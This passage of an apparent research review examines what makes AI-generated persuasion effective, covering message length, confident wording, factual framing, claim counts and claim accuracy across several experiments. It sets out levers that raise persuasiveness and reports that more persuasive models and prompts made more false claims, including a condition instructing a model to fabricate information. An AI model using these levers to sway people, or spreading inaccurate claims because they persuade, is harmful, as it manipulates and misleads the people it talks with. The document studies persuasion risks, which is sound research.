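| Words | 69.9 | 51.1 | 14.2 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Claude wrote almost five times as much as the humans, and at a much higher reading grade level, even though it was instructed to be brief and casual and to make occasional typing errors. The humans' higher type-token ratio (the share of words that are distinct) probably means little, because 14 words leave hardly any room for repetition.

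Liu and colleagues did not test whether reading grade explained Claude's advantage. DeepSeek wrote at about twice the humans' reading grade but was not significantly more persuasive overall, so difficult wording alone doesn't seem to be enough to make messages more persuasive. But this comparison is between two experiments, and it doesn't show whether harder wording made messages slightly more persuasive or less so.

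### Did length or tone explain the gap?

The researchers tested five other features using mediation analysis, which splits an effect into possible routes. They tested each feature alone and then all five together. None of these tests was in the plan they had published before collecting data. Claude led the humans by 7.6 percentage points, and the table shows how many of those points each feature could account for.

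| Feature | Claude compared with humans | Tested alone (95% interval) | Tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Many more | 6.5 (−0.02 to 12.2) | 4.8, not significant |
| Maximizers ("completely") | More | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.8) | 1.4, significant |
| Boosters ("very") | Fewer | 0.05 (−0.8 to 0.9) | 0.3, not significant |
| Hedges ("maybe") | Fewer | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.3) | −0.2, not significant |
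| Positive or negative tone | No clear difference | −0.15 (−0.5 to 0.1) | −0.2, not significant |

Maximizers are the only feature that passes both tests, and Liu and colleagues conclude that length isn't enough by itself. However, their results don't show that length matters less than maximizers. The estimate for length is about four times as large and would account for most of Claude's lead, but its interval is so wide that the true value could be close to zero.

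The interval is wide because Claude nearly always wrote much more than the humans did. The published estimates imply that whether someone's partner was Claude or a human accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in word count, but less than a tenth of the variation in maximizers. The analysis can therefore hardly separate the effect of reading more words from the effect of talking to Claude. The effect of maximizers was easier to test because some humans used many of them and some Claude conversations contained few.

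Better evidence on length comes from the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. They randomly restricted an AI to short, slow replies, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only 6 to 7 points, and they found the restricted AI more humanlike. This suggests that the long replies persuaded people mainly through their content, although ratings given after a conversation may partly reflect whether it was convincing.

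Writing slightly more does not seem to make messages much more persuasive. After training with the AI that had beaten them, the elite debaters in the same study wrote 19% longer messages, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be chance. Their messages were still only about 59 words long, compared with 294 for the unrestricted AI, so this is weak evidence about larger differences in length.

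Liu and colleagues' result for tone also needs careful interpretation. Their score runs from negative to positive, so a furious message and a delighted one would be at opposite ends, and a message that mixed anger with hope might look neutral. In the quiz, more positive wording was associated with higher compliance. Tone couldn't explain Claude's lead, because Claude was no more positive than the humans, but it could still predict persuasion. Successful persuasion may also make the wording more positive, because persuaders often write things like "exactly" when a quiz taker agrees with them.

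### Confident wording and hedging

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a tendency psychologists call the confidence heuristic. If language models express more certainty than humans do, this could help them persuade, particularly when the listener cannot check what they say.

Besides maximizers, Liu and colleagues counted hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", which express caution, and boosters, such as "very" and "strongly", which are a step weaker than maximizers. The confidence heuristic predicts that maximizers should help and hedges should hurt, but the data supported only the prediction about maximizers. Humans hedged about 40% more often than the models, but hedging did not predict compliance.

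The word lists may be responsible for some of this:

- The list of hedges includes "should" and "would", so "you should definitely pick this one" counts as hedged.
- The list of boosters includes "so", "right", "too" and "well". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these words have many other uses.
- "Largely" is on both of those lists.
- The list of maximizers has only eight words and leaves out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the sample conversations that the researchers published.

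Word counts also miss confidence expressed in ordinary words. One human persuader told a quiz taker that Charles Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier*, and that it was named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. This is false and sounds very certain, but it contains no maximizer, such as "completely".

Maximizers were again associated with higher compliance in DeepSeek's messages, but DeepSeek used them more often than Claude and was less persuasive. If confident wording helped DeepSeek, something else about its messages must have offset the benefit.

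The strongest evidence against confident wording as a general explanation is still the June 2026 result from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. Their AI kept its full persuasive lead over humans after they adjusted for confident wording. It used fewer boosters and maximizers than the humans did, but also fewer hedges.

The disagreement may come from the difference between a quiz and a political argument. A quiz-taker who has never heard of Edvard Munch can judge an answer by little except how sure their partner sounds, whereas someone discussing a government policy can weigh the reasons. The models also had different instructions. Liu and colleagues told Claude to write short messages without disclaimers or apologies, which probably made it sound more certain. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told their models to persuade by supplying information.

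The 2026 study deserves more weight on political persuasion because it included 6,923 persuadees and several newer models. But neither study assigned confident wording at random, so its effect on its own remains unknown. Researchers could measure it by having a model write a confident and a cautious version of the same argument and showing each to different people, with enough participants to detect a difference.

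### Emotional and factual framing

Asking a model for emotional or factual messages tests the effect of tone more directly than counting the emotional words in its output. The available evidence leans towards factual messages. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that messages prompted to be emotional appear to persuade less than those prompted to be logical and unemotional. It cites experiments by Simchon and colleagues (2024) and by Bai and colleagues.

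This evidence is weaker than that summary might suggest. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 4,829 people in total. They mainly found that messages written by language models changed attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban, but this finding doesn't isolate the effect of the messages' tone.

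Even a direct comparison of emotional and factual messages would be hard to interpret, because a model asked for an emotional message may also change its length or replace statistics with a story. Marusich and colleagues note that asking models for different persuasive styles produces texts of substantially different lengths, and that limiting the length can make the text less persuasive. If the factual version is more persuasive, the reason may be its extra information rather than its calmer tone.

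In their own experiment, Marusich and colleagues avoided part of this problem. They had GPT-4o predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income, then explain its prediction in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. The three styles were fairly similar in word count and reading level, but the extreme version contained exaggerated and manipulative language. The researchers randomly assigned 320 people to see explanations in one of these styles or the prediction alone, and each person made 20 decisions.

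Style made no significant difference to how often people decided correctly, but explanations made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. With about 80 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of style. It also measured whether people accepted a prediction about a stranger, which may work differently from changing their view on a political issue.

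Together, these studies give little reason to think that emotional writing explains why AI is persuasive, but they don't show that emotion never helps. It might help a charity appeal even if it doesn't help an argument about pension reform, and a general instruction to "be emotional" may be a poor way to get a moving message from a model.

### Features that mark text as AI-written

AI-written text often has a recognisable style, but that style may not be what persuades people. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) describes the style in detail. The study used 1,500 persuasive texts written by humans, taken from news articles, posts by diplomats and officials, and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four language models then produced new versions of each text. Depending on the prompt, a model had to paraphrase the original,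 make its persuasion subtler, make it stronger, or write freely from a one-sentence summary.

The researchers compared each human text with its AI counterpart on 196 linguistic features. For each feature, they divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get paired Cohen's *d*. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1 means the AI version scores higher in about 84% of pairs.

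One of the clearest markers was the share of different content words (words such as nouns and verbs that carry most of the meaning), with a *d* between 0.70 and 1.41 in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. AI-written texts also tended to repeat words less and to contain more commas and dashes, and they had fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". The AI texts had the more varied vocabulary in this study, whereas the human texts did in the quiz. Length probably explains the difference, because the human and AI texts were similar in length in this study, while Claude wrote five times as much as the humans in the quiz.

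Modzelewski and colleagues did not measure whether any of these texts changed anyone's opinion, so their results show how to recognise AI-written persuasion but don't explain why it works. For example, varied vocabulary is one of the strongest signs of AI authorship, but type-token ratio, a similar measure, did not predict persuasiveness among the 24 models. Conversely, positive wording was associated with higher compliance in the quiz, although it did not distinguish Claude from the humans.

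The models used more comparative and superlative adverbs when asked for stronger persuasion, and used "might" more often when asked for subtler persuasion. These changes affected how easily other language models could tell that a text was persuasive. For texts based on news articles, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 out of 1 at this task on the human originals, 0.81 on the strengthened versions and 0.40 on the subtle ones. These scores don't measure whether the texts change people's opinions. An obviously persuasive text may fail, and a subtle one may work better because readers don't notice the attempt.

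Recognising an AI's style may not protect people much either. In the quiz experiment, 91% of those who talked to Claude correctly identified it as an AI, yet it was still more persuasive than the humans. About half of those with a human partner wrongly believed they were talking to an AI. They complied about as much as those who guessed correctly, so believing a partner was an AI did not appear to make people resist it. Each of these two groups had only about 160 people, however, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

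## The number of factual claims

The number of factual claims has predicted persuasion better than reading grade, emotional language or confident wording, whose links to persuasion have been weak or inconsistent. In two large sets of experiments, groups of conversations with more fact-checkable claims tended to produce larger changes in opinion, and models told to argue with facts were more persuasive than models told to tell stories or appeal to values. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from one research team. When another team gave the same fact-based instructions to newer models, some became less persuasive.

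### Eight sets of instructions

*The levers of political persuasion* reports the earlier set of three experiments, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Each had roughly 20,000 to 30,000 participants. Nineteen language models argued for 707 political positions. Ten came from YouGov opinion polls. The researchers built the other 697 from a longer list of YouGov topics and from positions that GPT-4o wrote on 15 policy areas, such as healthcare and immigration. With so many issues, the average results can't depend much on one topic where facts happen to be persuasive.

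Participants rated three statements about their issue before and after chatting with a model for two to ten turns. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The table compares the other seven with it, averaged over all three experiments.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt |
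|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 points |
| All strategies | Use any of the other strategies, or none, as it saw fit | +1.37 points |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK parliament | +1.26 points |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important people | +0.04 points |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | −0.02 points |
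| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values | −0.78 points |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing | −1.53 points |

Each of these differences has a 95% interval of about ±0.45 points. Storytelling and norms therefore had no detectable effect, but moral reframing and deep canvassing made the models less persuasive than simply asking them to persuade. Compared with the control group, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34, a relative gain of 27%.

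The information prompt was the most persuasive in three of the four sets of conversations (the first experiment had two). In the other set, on the ten YouGov positions, the debate prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.97 points and the information prompt beat it by 1.41, a difference that could easily be chance. The penalty for deep canvassing varied more, from 0.7 to 3.5 points.

At least for AI persuaders, the prompt comparison supports researchers who argue that new information moves most people in the same direction, whatever they believed at the start. This view has long conflicted with some theories of politically motivated reasoning, according to which people resist facts that threaten their side, so a persuader should appeal to their identity and values instead.

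Stories and careful listening may still persuade people in other settings. Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigns, in which a person does the listening. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that such methods may work less well for an AI if people see it as less empathic. A storytelling prompt also asks the model for personal experiences, which a language model doesn't have. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so a model that spent the first few asking questions had fewer left for arguments.

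### Counting the claims

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that someone could look up and find to be true or false. The invented sentence "Train fares rose by 6% last year, and commuters deserve better" contains one such claim, because the second half is an opinion. The researchers had GPT-4o pick out every such claim in the models' messages. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or about 0.7 per message. Another model with web search then rated whether each claim was true. The count includes both true and false claims.

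To check the counting, the team hired two professional fact-checkers, who counted the claims in 198 messages themselves. Their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.90). That is good agreement, with two limits:

- **It can hide consistent miscounting.** If GPT-4o found exactly twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The ranking of prompts would not change, but any estimate of the effect per claim would be half what it should be.
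- **The sample was unusual.** All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers chose them to cover the range from 0 to 10 claims evenly. Most ordinary messages contain few claims or none, and agreement on these may be lower.

Papers often call the claim count "information density", although it is a total for the whole conversation and isn't adjusted for the number of words.

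The prompts produced very different claim counts. The differences were largest in the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Prompt (third experiment) | Claims per conversation | Average final opinion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | 74.5 |
| Debate | 12.8 | 72.8 |
| All strategies | 12.4 | 73.6 |
| Norms | 12.0 | 70.8 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | 70.9 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 71.7 |
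| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | 69.9 |

Final opinion was highest under the prompt with by far the most claims and lowest under the two prompts with the fewest. The norms prompt was an exception, because its conversations contained almost three times as many claims as those with the basic prompt but were about 0.9 points less persuasive. Many of these claims were presumably about who else supports the policy. If so, a fact about other people's opinions may persuade less than a fact about the policy itself, but a simple count doesn't distinguish between them.

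### The correlation and the slope

Across the eight prompts, the correlation between claim count and final opinion was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The preprint gives 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The interval is this wide because there were only eight prompts, and adding participants would not have changed that. An ordinary correlation of 0.77 across eight points would have an interval from about 0.14 to 0.96.

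The slope looks much more precise. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion on average (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The researchers fitted a line through 32 averages, one for each prompt in each of the four sets of conversations. But all four sets use the same eight prompts, so a prompt's other effects are repeated in every set. If the information prompt also makes a model sound more authoritative, for example, that will push up the slope in all four. The interval is therefore probably too narrow for predicting the effect of a new prompt.

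Participants' own ratings gave a similar result. Across the prompts, how much people said they had learned correlated with final opinion at 0.90 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.00). They gave these ratings after the conversation, so people the model had already persuaded may have rated the conversation as more informative.

The researchers also asked how much of the difference in persuasiveness between all their conditions went with the claim count. A condition here means a particular combination of experiment, model, training method, prompt and use of personal data. The calculation had three steps:

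1. A machine-learning model predicted the average claim count in each condition.
2. A regression predicted people's final opinions from their initial opinions, the experiment they were in and the predicted claim count.
3. The researchers compared this regression with one that left out claims, and with one that also included a direct prediction of each condition's persuasiveness. The last of these served as a ceiling on what any property of the conditions could explain.

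To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the regression without claims explains 60.0% of the variation in final opinions, adding claims raises this to 61.1%, and the ceiling is 62.5%. Claims then account for 1.1 of the remaining 2.5 percentage points, or 44%.

The real result was also 44%, and it rose to 75% among models that their developers had post-trained. These are large shares of the differences between conditions. Most of the variation in whether individual people changed their minds is unrelated to their condition, so these percentages don't apply to it.

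The number of claims also leaves much of the difference in persuasion between conditions unexplained. When the team used a reward model to select the most promising replies from open models, persuasion rose by 2.32 points and the number of claims rose by 1.15. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the gain.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

If claims matter this much, an AI should have an advantage over any human who has to type, because it can produce far more claims in the same time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments, published in June 2026, with 18,978 conversations in total. Three measured opinions on ten UK policy positions, and the fourth measured charitable donations.

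A computer assigned each participant on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group that had a neutral chat. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. The AI persuaders were six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the three opinion experiments, all six used the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier study.

The researchers made an effort to find strong human opponents. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

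| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers from a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
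| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Coached debaters | 43 | Elite debaters who returned for about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average result across all three experiments. The debaters also chose the ten positions, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively.

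The coaching used a tool built around the AI that had beaten the debaters. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own past conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to 4.6. At 0.30 points per claim, this predicts a gain of about half a point. The measured gain was 1.0 point, but it was too uncertain to test that prediction.

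Human persuaders' results didn't seem to depend on an explicitly factual approach. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### Holding the AI to human speed and length

In the second experiment, the researchers restricted some of the AI persuaders to roughly the message length and writing speed of an elite debater. Speed was easy to control, because the platform could simply hold each reply back for about a minute and a half. Length was harder, because models don't reliably follow instructions about word counts. The researchers therefore adjusted the instructions each day according to what a model had written so far:

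new target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

"Share collected" is the fraction of the planned conversations that had already taken place. Suppose the goal is an average of 51 words, 40% of the conversations are done, and the model has averaged 60 words so far. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. If the model averages 45 words for the rest of the experiment, its overall average will be 51. In the actual experiment, the final average was 55 words.

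This restriction cut the claim count from about 37 to about 12 and the persuasive effect by 4.2 points. It also eliminated the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters, leaving the two level (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of turns hardly changed (6.4 with the restriction and 6.5 without), so people weren't simply giving up on the slower AI.

The total number of claims seems to matter more than their density. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply and roughly 1,900 words in a typical conversation, with about one claim every 50 words. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words, with a claim roughly every 30 words, so its messages had more claims per word but were less persuasive.

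The restricted AI's tie with the coached debaters is harder to explain by the number of claims alone. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters made fewer than 5, so it should still have been more persuasive if only the number mattered. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or argued better from the ones they had. There is a similar hint in the statistical analysis. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found that human persuaders were 0.9 points less persuasive than the AI when the restricted AI was left out (95% interval for the difference −3.0 to 1.1), and 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included (−0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is clearly distinct from zero. The number of claims could account for all of the unrestricted AI's lead over humans, but the intervals are also consistent with other differences worth 2 or 3 points.

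The lost claims may not be what made the AI less persuasive, because its replies also became shorter and slower. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues raise the possibility that long, fast messages leave people less opportunity to think of objections. If that were the main reason for the AI's lead, slowing its replies would make it less persuasive even if they contained the same facts. Researchers could test speed and length separately, for example by having some people wait 90 seconds for each long reply while others get short replies at once.

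### What a fit across 13 groups can tell us

Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the fit between claim count and persuasive effect was 89%. Claims were counted on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 is the same step as going from 20 to 40. The fit was similar for the human groups alone (89%) and the AI groups alone (90%).

The figure for humans is weak as independent confirmation because these experiments had only four groups of human persuaders. With four points, two unrelated quantities would show a fit at least this close about 6% of the time. The data on individuals are somewhat better evidence: human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Longer messages usually contain more claims, but when the researchers put claims and words into the same analysis, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. This suggests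 that padding a message wouldn't do as much as adding facts.

A predictor can closely fit group averages and still explain little of the variation between individuals, because averaging removes almost all the differences between people. Suppose the effects of the 13 groups have a standard deviation of 3 points, and opinion changes among people within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. Even a perfect predictor of the group averages would then explain only about 4% of the variation between people.

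Groups with more claims did better on average, but within a group, the conversations with the most claims might be among the least successful. This could happen if people who disagree strongly keep objecting and prompt the persuader to make more claims, but don't change their minds.

### Extending the slope too far

The restricted AI made about 25 fewer claims per conversation. At the 2025 slope of 0.30 points per claim, it should have lost 7.5 points, but it lost 4.2. Uncertainty in the two estimates doesn't explain the gap. The slope's 95% interval implies a loss between 5.8 and 9.5 points, while the interval for the observed loss runs from 2.8 to 5.5.

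One likely reason is that additional claims matter less when there are already many. The 2025 slope comes mostly from conversations with fewer than 13 claims, and only one of its 32 averages was above 13. The drop from 37 to 12 claims lies almost entirely above this range. The curve also shows signs of flattening within the 2025 data. The table compares the information prompt with the basic prompt in each set of conversations.

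| Set of conversations | Claims, basic prompt | Claims, information prompt | Gain in persuasion | Gain per extra claim | Gain per doubling of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first | 2.4 | 8.9 | 1.41 points | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| Experiment 1, second | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.65 points | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Experiment 2 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 2.05 points | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Experiment 3 | 4.3 | 21.8 | 2.81 points | 0.16 | 1.2 |

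The gain per claim was lowest in the third experiment, where the information prompt produced the most claims. It was 0.16 points, close to the 0.17 points per claim that the restricted AI lost. The gain per doubling varies somewhat less between the sets than the gain per claim, as expected if returns diminish. With only four comparisons, each uncertain by about a point, this is weak evidence of diminishing returns at best.

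A curve based on doublings doesn't predict the 2026 result either. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so at 0.7 to 1.4 points per doubling, the restriction should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by between 1 and 2.5 points. The actual loss was larger than that but smaller than the straight line predicts. The curve does better on the gap between the unrestricted AI and the coached debaters. Going from 4.6 claims to 37 is about three doublings, and the AI was 4.1 points ahead, or about 1.4 points per doubling.

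These figures are consistent with the restriction having reduced persuasion by more than the loss of claims alone would explain. Short replies leave little room to explain why a fact matters, and long pauses may make people lose interest. But the two studies also used different models, issues and control groups, and may not have counted claims in exactly the same way, so a difference of 2 points is weak evidence for this explanation.

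The slope of 0.30 is best understood as a summary of the 2025 conversations. Applied to a model that makes 100 claims instead of 22, it would predict an extra 23 points of persuasion, well over the unrestricted AI's entire effect of about 13 points.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open three explanations, which have different implications for writing a persuasive message and for resisting one.

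Each factual claim may persuade a little. Someone who hears that a policy has cut costs, reduced waiting times and worked in another country would then move slightly after each fact. If every claim added the same amount, persuasion would rise in a straight line with the number of claims, but the gains are smaller at high claim counts. The explanation could still be right, because people may stop taking in new facts after a while.

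It may also be that one claim does most of the work, but a different one for each person. A parent might care only about the effect of a policy on schools, and a shopkeeper only about its effect on rents. A persuader who doesn't know which fact will matter can improve the odds by offering many. If each claim has a 5% chance of being the right one, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

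where *n* is the number of claims. This gives 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. Another 25 claims would raise it only to 96%, so returns diminish without anyone getting tired of facts. A persuader who could find out in advance what someone cares about would then need far fewer claims.

The last possibility is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Psychologists have studied this kind of shortcut since at least the 1980s. If this shortcut explains the results, thirty weak facts might work about as well as thirty strong ones, particularly on people who are skimming.

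Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask people which consideration matters most to them, then randomly give them either one fact about it or that fact plus twenty others. If one well-chosen claim accounts for most of the persuasive effect, the single fact should be nearly as persuasive as the long list. Researchers could also compare twenty different facts with a few facts reworded to look like twenty. If the reworded list worked just as well, that would suggest that people use the number of claims as a cue. Current data can't separate the explanations, because a model that makes more claims gives people more information, more chances to find a fact they care about and a more impressive list all at once.

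### The same prompt on newer models

If the information prompt works because it produces more facts, it should help most models that follow it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information prompt to seven newer models and compared it with a plain request to persuade. They assigned the prompts at random in two experiments with Americans, one on the minimum wage and one on college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Their main outcome was the share of people who took the model's side, so the percentage points below refer to shares of people.

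| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

Averaged over the models, the information prompt had no advantage over the plain prompt. On immigration it scored slightly lower in both experiments (19.6 against 21.0 points, then 15.8 against 18.4), and on the minimum wage the two were within a point of each other.

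Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt's effect depends on the model. The evidence is stronger for the drops than for the gains. The drop for GPT-4.1 is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is larger but less precisely estimated, because the effects varied between issues. On immigration, it appears whichever side GPT-5 argued. Most of the gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be noise.

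The results also depend on how the outcome is measured. Participants answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to a yes-or-no measure. This ignores anyone who moved from "strongly disagree" to "disagree". On the full scale, the information prompt was slightly ahead in all four combinations of issue and experiment, by the equivalent of 0.1 to 1.6 points on a 0–100 scale. The average benefit may therefore have been smaller than the 2.29 points in the UK, rather than absent. GPT-4.1 still did worse with the information prompt on the full scale, by the equivalent of about 2.4 points.

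The losses for OpenAI's models are surprising because, in the UK experiments, two other OpenAI models gained more from the same prompt than an earlier version of GPT-4o did. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

GPT-5 seems to have followed its instructions. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate the use of ten strategies in 4,790 conversations from their second experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5. For every model, including GPT-5, conversations with the information prompt scored higher on named sources, evidence and numbers. GPT-5 therefore offered more evidence with this prompt, even though it persuaded fewer people. The same check isn't possible for GPT-4.1 because a technical fault prevented the survey from saving its conversations.

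The prompt may have displaced a more effective strategy. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to take a concrete step, such as calling their state representative. Of the ten strategies, this had the strongest association with opinion change, at 0.38 points on the five-point scale for each extra point in the strategy's rating. The association for sources and numbers was effectively zero (0.007, 95% interval −0.013 to 0.026).

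These associations are weak evidence about causes. A model is more likely to suggest calling a representative once someone has started to agree, so persuasion may lead to the call to action rather than the reverse. A model may also cite more statistics to someone who keeps resisting, which would hide any benefit the statistics had. The rating is also cruder than a claim count, since a conversation with ten statistics and one with thirty could both score 5. These associations therefore can't rule out the relationship that the UK experiments found.

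In an experiment, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead forbade the model to use facts. Chen and colleagues warn that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general, so a loss of persuasiveness wouldn't show that asking for extra facts helps.

In the three opinion experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, every AI persuader had the information prompt, and none was tested with a plain one. If the information prompt affects OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the models used, as it did GPT-5, then GPT-5.4 might have been more persuasive without it.

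## Whether the claims are true

The number of factual claims in a conversation helps predict how far it will move someone's opinion, but that number includes false claims as well as true ones. Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. The evidence mostly favours the explanation that a model asked for dozens of facts runs out of reliable ones, rather than that false claims persuade people better than true ones. However, it also suggests that false claims often persuade about as well as true ones.

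### Rating 466,769 claims

In the UK experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The model also gave a short reason for each rating and linked to its sources. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that standard, 81% of the claims were accurate, and the average score was 77.

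The two professional fact-checkers who had counted the claims in 198 messages also scored each message's accuracy. Their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88). The researchers had chosen these messages to cover the range of accuracy evenly, which makes a high correlation more likely. Most ordinary messages score near the top, so the correlation among them is probably lower.

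As with the claim counts, the model's scores could be consistently too high or too low despite a high correlation. If the model scored every claim 10 points too low, a claim that should have scored 55 would get 45 and count as inaccurate. Comparisons between prompts are therefore more reliable than the 81% figure.

### More facts, lower accuracy

The information prompt, which told models to persuade with facts and evidence, made the most persuasive models less accurate.

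| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The older GPT-4o from August 2024 lost significantly less accuracy. In the two rows for GPT-4.5, accuracy with the information prompt was 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second. That difference is larger than the drop the prompt caused in either experiment, so these percentages are only safe to compare within a single experiment.

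Newer and larger models weren't always more accurate. Accuracy rose with size among open models with identical post-training, but in the second experiment more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older than GPT-4.5, was about 13 percentage points more accurate. Some of the training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

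A lower share of true claims doesn't mean fewer true claims. If the March 2025 GPT-4o made 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and 10 with the others, in round figures, the totals are roughly:

| Prompt | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Others | 7.8 | 2.2 |

People who talked to the information-prompted model heard about four times as many false claims and twice as many true ones. Both numbers were also higher in the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues identified. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is about 16 true claims instead of 5, and 7 false ones instead of 1. Either increase could account for the extra persuasion.

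### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information in some conversations and gave it the ordinary information prompt in others. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points and lowered the persuasive effect by 0.73 points, which was not a significant change. The published p-value implies a 95% interval for that change of about −1.7 to 0.3 points.

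This result rules out much benefit from telling that model to make things up. It is a weak test of whether falsehood itself persuades, because the instruction barely increased the share of false claims. The increase was 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every four conversations if each contains ten claims.

The researchers also ran a regression across all their conditions, predicting the average opinion change from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. The coefficient on inaccurate claims was not significantly positive in any of the three experiments. Because the regression holds the total number of claims constant, this coefficient measures what happens when false claims replace true ones, as when one conversation contains ten true claims and another contains seven true and three false. A coefficient of zero would therefore mean that false claims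 persuade as well as the true ones they replace, not that they fail to persuade.

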